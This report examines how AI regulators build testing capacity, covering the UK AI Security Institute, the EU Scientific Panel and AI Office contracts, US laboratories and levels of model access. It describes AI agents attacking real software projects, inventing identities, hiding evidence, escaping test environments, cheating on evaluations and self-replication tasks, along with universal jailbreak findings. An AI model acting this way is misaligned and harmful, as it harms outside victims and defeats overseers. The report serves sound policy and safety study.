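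The AI Security Institute grew quickly for a government body. By February 2024 it had hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30, according to progress reports on its blog. That month a parliamentary committee praised its "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". He told the same committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

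The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its 2026 job advert *Director AISI*. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. A regulator that wants 100 researchers can therefore expect to employ nearly 200 people. AISI's vacancies in October 2026 listed teams for cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, alignment and human influence, as well as a red team that attacks models as a hostile user would. A core technology team works alongside them.

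Under the arrangement in the advert, the institute has two leaders of equal rank. A chief research officer leads on science, and a director handles policy, national security and operations. This gives someone with a research background a permanent say in top-level decisions, which addresses one of the NRC's old weaknesses.

### Pay and recruitment rules

Apart from senior leaders, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can earn at most £145,000 a year, according to The Indian Express, and many of them turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. AISI offered its next director between £100,000 and £162,500. It therefore tried to remove the other reasons candidates might decline a job there, the worst of which was slow government hiring.

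British law normally requires civil service jobs to go to the best candidate after fair and open competition. That process is slow by the standards of leading AI researchers, who are used to starting about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI avoided the delay. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission, which enforces the recruitment rules, make exceptions that the needs of the civil service justify. Asking for an exception for every researcher would also have been slow, so in 2024 the Commission and AISI piloted "Class Approvals". The Commission approved a type of role in advance, and AISI could then fill a small number of those posts without asking again.

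The conditions matter as much as the speed. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report its appointments. The Commission raised the allowance only after seeing the reports. The Commission also publishes exceptions for senior posts, and its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that AISI used one to fill the post of Head of Testing with a temporary 24-month appointment.

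The drawback of this route is that appointments are short. A team of 100 people, all on two-year appointments, would have to replace or reappoint about 50 of them a year. An AI regulator probably also needs permanent posts for the people who maintain its tests and know why earlier tests went wrong.

### Shared tools

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles the parts common to most tests, such as sending prompts to a model, giving it tools to use and having another model grade the answers. A researcher can write a test once and run it on each new model. The institute later added a collection of ready-made tests, a program for reading the transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and a library for experiments on controlling such agents. In June 2026 it published parts of the engineering set-up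 behind its evaluations.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. A new regulator should use it too, because it would save the cost of building its own software, could rerun other bodies' tests, and could recruit people who already know the system. The regulator also needs a private set of tests, because companies can train on anything public.

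### What the team found about hacking

The best-known series from the AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a hacking task a model can finish by itself. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task a model completes at a chosen success rate, counted in the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the method. The researchers timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. They ran each model, found the task length at which its success rate was 80%, and fitted an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads or writes, per task. The limit keeps results comparable but understates what the models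 can do.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means almost threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Some of that change may come from the choice of period. The series in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, starts in early 2023, whereas the 4.7-month figure covers only the time since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step. Still, leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks implied 4.2 months.

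Two new models then exceeded both estimates. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert between eight and twelve hours, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. The set had no harder tasks, so AISI couldn't say how far above the trend the models were. AISI had first used the set to estimate a doubling time only months earlier.

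AISI also has two simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview completed the other range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-run company. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had done worse, so a test of one pre-release version can be out of date by launch.

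The Mythos tests checked Anthropic's earlier claim that the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. The time-horizon series is forward-looking, and a government can use it to estimate how long it has to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a closed model needs this figure, because it estimates how long the restriction would limit access before something similar is free to download.

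### Weapons knowledge and safeguards

In a biology experiment, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with help from frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

AISI did not state the interval's exact level, but even the lower end is a large effect. Someone who can write instructions may still be unable to carry them out, but AISI says that novices in its internal studies also succeeded at difficult laboratory work when they could consult a model. Those who consulted it more succeeded more often, although greater motivation may explain both.

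To test safeguards, the red team looks for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests. AISI says it has found one for every system it has tested. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick for biological misuse. On another model, released six months later, the work required a new method and more than seven hours, which AISI puts at about 40 times as long. That ratio compares only two models in the most heavily defended subject, and AISI found that other recent models could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available tricks.

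Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Protection depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into it, which supports the case for testing each company separately. These tests are confirmatory, because every company that deploys safeguards claims that they work. In February 2026 the red team also did anticipatory work, publishing an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This made the seven-hour figure a poor guide to how long a safeguard would hold.

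### Loss of control and persuasion

AISI's *Trends Report* tracks abilities a model would need to escape human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to copying itself to other computers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models passed 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps of installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI also searched over 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It found no model openly reasoning about sandbagging, but the search could miss a model that kept such reasoning out of its notes.

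The clearest evidence came from a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, when AI agents took prolonged, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later identified the model as Mythos 5 and the action as a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install. The agent invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions and then tried to disguise the evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Researchers stopped it after about an hour.

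AISI published an account of the incident, tightened the security of its tests and built a simulation of what had happened. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. The team hadn't thought to study this question before the incident. The incident also showed that a public laboratory can cause the harm it studies, so a regulator needs to secure its test environments before it runs ambitious tests.

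AISI studied persuasion by measuring people's political attitudes before and after they talked to a chatbot and comparing the change with that of a control group. Larger models persuaded more. Training a model specifically to persuade had an even greater effect, and small open-source models trained this way could rival much larger ones. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

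A separate study was more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But when AISI compared chatbots with internet searches in randomised trials, both raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones by almost the same amount. A model built to persuade may do harm that a general chatbot answering questions does not. All of this work was anticipatory, since no developer had made a safety claim about elections for AISI to check.

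### What the results changed

There is no public sign that an AISI result has stopped or delayed a release. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and by then the company had already decided not to release it to the public. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. AISI published a warning to the prime minister the same day, but the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* doesn't connect the two.

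Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the safeguard problems his team reports and "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in safeguards is due to AISI, because the companies were adding new layers of protection at the same time.

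No law appears to be based on AISI's findings either. When an MP complained in May 2026 that voluntary commitments through the institute were not enough, the minister pointed to existing regulation and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

AISI has had more influence on what ministers worry about. Its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he quoted their conclusions to a parliamentary committee. The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though the directors "remain highly uncertain" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times). Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an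 international agreement in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The letter was influential, but its evidence was only partly independent. Although it drew on AISI's three years of research, many of its statistics were the developers' own internal estimates, according to the summary in Inc. Russia. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and OpenAI estimated that its average researcher directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day. AISI acknowledged that it used company estimates. The speed of AI research inside companies meets every test for a question to study in-house, yet even the best-staffed public team in the field had to rely heavily on the companies' numbers to study it.

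### How such a team fails

A public team can turn into a free testing service for developers. AISI shares its results with the companies and keeps much of its research private. Developers get expert attackers at public expense, and the team has to schedule its work around their release dates. The public still benefits when a company fixes a flaw, whoever paid to find it, but the testing takes up time that staff would otherwise have spent on research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI's work revolves around access to unreleased models, which it briefly lost in autumn 2026, and that doing less of this testing would free up capacity. They want it to set requirements for private testing firms instead, though they also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Unlike AISI, a regulator can order developers to run the routine tests at their own expense and save its staff for checking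 samples and for questions the developers haven't asked.

The team may also test only what is easy to test. A computer can score a hacking task by checking whether the attacker found a hidden piece of text, but harm to people is harder to score. In a Commons speech, *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds objected that AISI's analysis of models before release hadn't prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. AISI could reply that it neither approves models nor controls what companies do with its advice, but the minister's 2025 letter had listed child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, so it can't treat this kind of harm as outside its job. The team can guard against this bias by writing down each question before choosing a test, and by publishing the important questions for which no good test exists.

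The failure people most often predict for an in-house team is losing its staff, but there is little public evidence of this at AISI. Two former staff members who have spoken or written about their work went to non-profits. RAND's *Antony Declercq* profiles the institute's former head of institutional strategy, who now works at RAND, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* interviews a former senior adviser who is now at the Constellation Institute. Neither held a technical research post, and two cases are too few to show where the researchers go.

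AI companies still attract people in government. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked what checks the government had made before letting the chair of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, keep that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She also asked how the government would prevent commercially valuable information from leaking. AISI's own chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic shares after joining. Before it hires, a regulator needs written rules on shares, job offers and a waiting period before former staff work on the same company's models. If the waiting period is too long, though, the best candidates won't apply.

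The institute has also changed leaders quickly. Adam Beaumont was interim director in the spring of 2026, and by November two directors had replaced him. On 23 September Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director.

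## Using outside experts, laboratories and contractors

Even AISI's hundred or so technical staff can't cover every hazard, and most regulators will start with far fewer. Regulators can fill the gaps by asking independent scientists for advice, paying private evaluators to build tests, using other government bodies' laboratories or developing tests jointly with a company. The European Union relies mainly on scientific advisers and paid evaluators. Its AI Office can fine AI companies, so these outsiders' findings can lead directly to enforcement.

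### How the Commission chose its Scientific Panel

Article 68 of the AI Act created the Scientific Panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its working rules. The European Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Recruiting part-time advisers therefore took almost a year. They started two months before the AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, on 2 August 2026.

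Applicants to the European Commission's scientific panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific work on AI or its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), including testing models, cyberattacks, companies' security against theft, and measuring the computing power used in training.

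Each EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), should also have at least one member on the panel and may have no more than three. People from these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. If every country supplies a suitable candidate, the one-per-country minimum fills half the panel before candidates from different countries are compared on expertise. The Commission may depart from this minimum if following it would leave a gap in expertise.

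On the European Commission's published list, seven countries have the maximum of three members and only Liechtenstein has none. Eleven members come from outside the area, one fewer than the limit allows. They include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, and Miles Brundage of the United States. The limits cover members' nationality but not where they work. Three members work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. One of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

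The quotas probably reduce the panel's expertise somewhat, since a few countries have most of the people who test frontier models. But they give every EU country a national among the experts whose advice may lead to a fine on an American company. National authorities can also ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, which is easier if they know someone on it.

### Time, pay and secrecy

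Members keep their ordinary jobs, mostly in universities. The Commission's call specifies neither a daily rate nor a number of days. The Commission asks members to attend meetings, comment on documents and "dedicate the necessary effort" to their tasks. It pays travel costs, but pays for work only when the AI Office has requested the task and appointed the member as rapporteur (lead author) or contributor. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors, so most of the 60 members earn nothing from the panel at any given time.

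This arrangement is cheap, but it gives the AI Office a good deal of influence over what the panel works on. Members may prepare an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but on a plain reading of the regulation they are not paid for it, because the AI Office did not request the work. Few academics can spend several unpaid weeks on a legal document that the company concerned will probably contest.

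Panel members promise in writing to keep confidential what they learn. The rules on EU classified information also apply to them, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks these obligations. The Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, along with the panel's opinions, except where an opinion would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Members must declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, including research funding for the organisation where they work. They must also disclose relevant interests of their close family.

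### A qualified alert, step by step

The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also put a model in that category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

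Any panel members can start work on an alert without asking the AI Office. To question outsiders, at least three members must request a hearing, which the chair may then ask the panel's secretariat to organise. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat together.

Getting documents from the company is harder. A rapporteur already appointed by the secretariat must win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and then explain to the AI Office why the task is impossible without the documents and why the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read the reply, for a limited time and through a secure system.

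The panel can issue the alert only if a majority of all its members, 31 of 60, vote for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The alert must identify the company, give its contact details, and set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure channel and can correct or withdraw it later.

The AI Office then has two weeks to handle the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until the panel has supplied it. The AI Office can close the alert or act on it, and the regulation does not require it to explain a closure. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then demand information from the company, evaluate the model itself or request changes. The Commission can also use the alert to classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings duties such as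 assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. When the AI Office acts, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

The procedure protects companies against an alert from a few alarmed individuals, which is reasonable, given the possible consequences. But it suits slow-moving dangers better than fast ones. If the panel needs company documents, it may wait two weeks for the AI Office's decision, then for the company's reply, then for a vote and another two weeks for a response. By then the model may have been on sale for more than a month.

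### The October meeting

The panel's first urgent business came in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly broken out of companies' test environments over the summer. In the best-known case, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 agents that jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. She listed incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Members also discussed models that improve their successors and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

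The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Virkkunen said the office had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That was four weeks after the special meeting.

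Punto Informatico also says the panel's advice led to requests about security, outside testing and monitoring. But the AI Office had sent companies binding requests on those subjects on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission credits the panel only with questions about the incidents.

The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by 25 November 2026, when it published its account of the panel's latest meeting. It may have received one confidentially, because the regulation's list of what the Commission must publish does not include alerts. But an alert would have achieved little in this case, because its main effect is to prompt the AI Office to use its powers, and the office was already using them. Alerts would matter more if the AI Office had missed a danger or did not want to examine one.

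A legal dispute could also make it harder to issue an alert about an incident like this. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If a court disagrees with the official, the panel could end up warning about models that the AI Office has no power over.

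### What the panel cannot do

Before the Commission had chosen any members, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser, called the scientific panel one of Europe's most influential bodies for governing digital technology (Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). Its influence comes entirely from advice. It has no laboratory, computers or budget for experiments, and only the Commission can demand anything from a company. If the panel doubted a developer's claim that novices gain little from a model when they try to make a weapon, it could criticise the developer's experiment but not repeat it. The Commission may appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but they would need the AI Office's access and equipment.

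The panel has also started slowly. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first in person. Almost six months after their appointment, members were still discussing what initial work to do on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. That pace is quick for an unpaid committee, but Anthropic released several frontier models in the same six months.

The panel works well as a source of questions, as the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Sixty experts from different fields are more likely than a small office to notice that something is missing from a company's account, but somebody else has to run the tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter* summarizes a proposal by an analyst named Farrell, who wants the EU to combine its regulatory power with technical expertise like Britain's and to strengthen the panel and third-party testing (*The EU AI Act Newsletter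 #101*).

### The AI Office's staff and contracts

The AI Office has technical staff who draft requests to companies, analyse the replies and can evaluate a model when the replies are not enough. The Joint Research Centre adds scientists who study methods, such as how to use cheap benchmarks to choose which models to put through expensive tests. People disagree about whether there are enough of these staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Virkkunen herself said that the office had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies have to report them. She added that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing, a problem that more staff in Brussels would not fix.

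The AI Office turned to contractors to build tests. Its €9,080,000 tender had six lots, five of them for particular risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the amounts for four of the lots.

| Lot | Maximum value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
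| Cyberattack | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Wider social risks, and a sixth lot | about €2.3 million together |

The last figure is the total minus the others. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the tender opened on 17 July 2025, with bids due by 25 August. The Commission awarded contracts before the end of the year. Hiring contractors took about half as long as appointing the panel.

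A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and attacks models to find their weaknesses, won the three-year weapons contract, according to the announcement *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The other members are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp. They will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could contribute to an attack, agree on thresholds for concern, and then build tests to show whether a model has reached them. The contract's €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, which might pay for four or five full-time specialists but not for many experiments with human participants.

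The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, required contractors to build new tests that are private to the Commission. This is the tender's most valuable condition, but private tests are useful only while someone at the AI Office can run them, tell when a model has failed for a trivial reason, and update them for the next generation of models.

The Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, for its work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). METR knows frontier models well partly because it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, but those ties may give it a conflict of interest. Developers could also object that its head, Beth Barnes, has put the risk of an AI takeover at whole percentage points and told a podcast audience that they "should freak out". A company facing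 a fine will quote that remark. The AI Office can answer by publishing its decision criteria before the contractors see any results, and by having its own staff score a sample of the tests.

### When advisers also work for evaluators

Several panel members work for organisations that test AI models or hope to. Adam Gleave, for instance, is the chief executive of FAR.AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*. FAR.AI was already leading the weapons consortium when he joined the panel. The AI Office pays his organisation to build tests while he advises the office on enforcing the rules, including how to test models. The regulation allows this. It bars members from working for AI providers or having contracts with them that could affect their independence, but has no similar rule about contracts with the Commission or working for a private evaluator.

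Advisers employed by evaluators could steer the regulator towards more outside testing, which would bring their employers work, or towards the methods their employers already use. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so their staff may hesitate to vote for an alert against a company that could end that access. Both problems can arise without bad faith, and people tend to believe in methods they have spent years developing, whoever pays them.

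The main reply is that few people know how to test these models, and many of them work for such evaluators. A panel without them would have to judge companies' experiments with little experience of running them. The regulation also offers some protection. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest before giving a member a task. If it hires a member to evaluate a model, it must check whether that could compromise the member's panel work and, if so, pass the work to someone else. Members' declarations are public, and none of the 60 members can issue an alert alone.

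These protections are strongest for alerts, where 31 people have to agree. They are weaker when a few members shape the panel's agenda, as they did in November, when the AI Office invited them to suggest topics and discussed the scope of work on evaluations. The secretariat that manages conflicts of interest also belongs partly to the AI Office, which hires the contractors. The simplest fix would be to bar members from acting as rapporteur or contributor on any subject where their employer holds or is bidding for a contract, while still letting them answer colleagues' questions.

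### American national laboratories

The United States can draw on laboratories that already have much of the expertise Europe is buying. The Department of Energy's national laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so some of their staff know classified information that most employees of AI companies are not legally allowed to see. They can write questions that test whether a model gives away dangerous nuclear knowledge, and mark the answers in secret. A private evaluator can do this only if its staff have security clearance.

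Anthropic has worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency and national laboratories to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. For biology, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study in 2024 of how well a model helps experts and novices with practical laboratory work. This kind of study is closer to the real danger than a written test, but it needs laboratories, safety staff and weeks of participants' time.

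The companies entered these partnerships voluntarily. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing compulsory. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day if they release an advanced model without complying. The department would then have both scientists, which the EU's AI Office lacks, and power over companies, which CAISI lacks.

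The Department of Energy would also have a conflict of interest, because it wants American AI to succeed and uses commercial models in its own laboratories. An AI regulator that uses the laboratories could limit this problem as the NRC does, by setting the questions and paying for the work itself. Secrecy is harder to manage, because a regulator that can't show a company or a court the questions behind a result will struggle to defend a decision based on it.

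### CAISSI's chemistry test

CAISSI took a cheaper route in February 2025, when it signed a cooperative research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI models for businesses and governments. Under such agreements a federal body can contribute staff and facilities but can't pay its partner. The result was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale published in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale says the government chose the subject.

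The questions cover "dual-use" chemistry, which is knowledge that could help either an ordinary chemist or a poisoner. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctoral training checked them. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without understanding much chemistry. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

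The finding about refusals matters more to a regulator than the accuracy figures. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This points to a weakness in the safeguards, which developers can work on. The accuracy figures are harder to use because they measure what models know, while the danger depends on how much more a novice could do with a model than with a search engine. AISI's virus experiment measured that difference directly.

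DualChem took 20 months from agreement to publication, which is slow for a question-and-answer test. Scale also has interests of its own. It sells services to the private sector, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" for any subject the government wanted. The government would then depend on one supplier to understand all its tests.

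### Comparing the routes

| Route | Cost | Speed | Depth | Conflicts of interest | What the regulator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Travel, and pay for a few members | A year to appoint, then weeks for advice | Broad knowledge, no testing | Members' employers may sell tests | Opinions and contacts |
| Paid contracts | €1.2–2 million per hazard in the EU | About half a year to sign | Good on one hazard | Contractors also work with developers | Private tests, if its staff can run them |
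| National laboratories | Staff time, paid for by a government body | Slow where work is classified | Greatest on nuclear weapons | Their owner may promote AI | Results, but not always the evidence |
| Joint work with a company | Own staff time | 20 months for DualChem | A single benchmark | The partner may serve or belong to a developer | A test, for as long as it stays secret |

Panels are good at finding questions and criticising evidence. Contractors are the best choice when a regulator needs a test within a year and has nobody who can build it. Laboratories are best when the answer depends on state secrets or dangerous materials. Joint work with a company suits a regulator with little money, provided the subject does not favour the partner or its owners.

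The contract largely determines what the regulator keeps. The regulator should own the test questions, the code, the graders' instructions and the records of failed attempts, which teach a new team the most. Its staff should also work alongside the contractor, and the regulator should withhold the last payment until its staff have run the test on a new model without help. This takes up the time of scarce staff. But without at least one specialist per hazard, the regulator can't tell a good contractor from a bad one, and reports may go unread, as they did at the NRC in the 1980s.

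Relying on contractors is also risky because there are so few of them. A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, records an October 2025 contract with SaferAI that attracted one bid, and gives the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons". SaferAI also belongs to the EU's weapons consortium. SecureBio (2026) describes its work for the Commission as its second large government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI under its earlier name. Governments that hire the same evaluators may treat matching results as independent confirmation, even if the same people made the same mistake twice.

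## Getting access to the models

Staff, panel members and contractors need access to a model to test it. Most frontier models run on their developers' servers, so the developer decides what an outsider may see, how early and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes ways for outsiders to check AI companies, found that outsiders can often do little more than send a model questions and read its answers.

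### Seven levels of access

In 2023 and 2024 researchers argued about how much access outsiders need. Some proposed "structured access", in which a company keeps the model on its own servers and gives outsiders controlled ways to study it. Others objected that auditors miss too much if they can only send prompts and read answers (black-box access). Later researchers mostly accept this objection and ask what access each question requires. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into black-box, grey-box (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box (a full view). A regulator negotiating with a company needs finer levels than these three, because the company may agree to one level and refuse the next.

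| What the regulator can use | Hazard question it opens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can an ordinary customer make the model do? | Almost none |
| Interface without filters or refusals | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | Testers hold a more dangerous tool than customers do |
| Full reasoning | Did the model cheat, hold back or notice the test? | Rivals could use the text to train copies |
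| Fine-tuning | Could someone train the safeguards away, or draw out hidden ability? | Each experiment may create a more dangerous model |
| Internal activations | Does the model contain something its answers don't reveal? | Leaks about the model's design |
| Weights | Any question about the model itself, without the company watching | A thief keeps the model for good |
| Records of training and internal use | How does the model behave when nobody is testing it? | Training methods, staff privacy |

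A regulator can use the public interface for the price of an account, and it is the right place to test safeguards because most attackers start there too. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets a slightly higher minimum, under which testers can also control settings such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers. But the public interface combines a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with separate programs that block some questions and answers. If this system declines to explain how to grow a virus, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are withholding it.

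Testers who want to measure a model's ability need a version with the filters off and as few refusals as possible. When AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, Anthropic's usual safeguards for general release were disabled, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model attacked a real software project during that test, so the version that shows a hazard most clearly is also the riskiest one to run.

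The model's reasoning helps testers interpret a score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that it can help them distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit of ability. It can also expose cheating, which a tester who sees only the final answer may count as success. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In the Mythos 5 incident the reasoning showed that the model often treated real targets as simulated to justify continuing. Developers have a commercial reason to show customers only a summary, because a rival could train its own model on the full text. A regulator can promise not to pass the text on, so this is one of the easier levels of access to negotiate.

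Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. A tester can use it to remove refusals, which shows what a thief or a dishonest employee could do with the model. Training on examples of a task can also reveal an ability that prompting alone did not. The developers of some open protein models leave dangerous biological data out of the training material. AISI found that this filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo it. An AI company can fine-tune its model on its own servers, so the regulator never has to hold the altered model.

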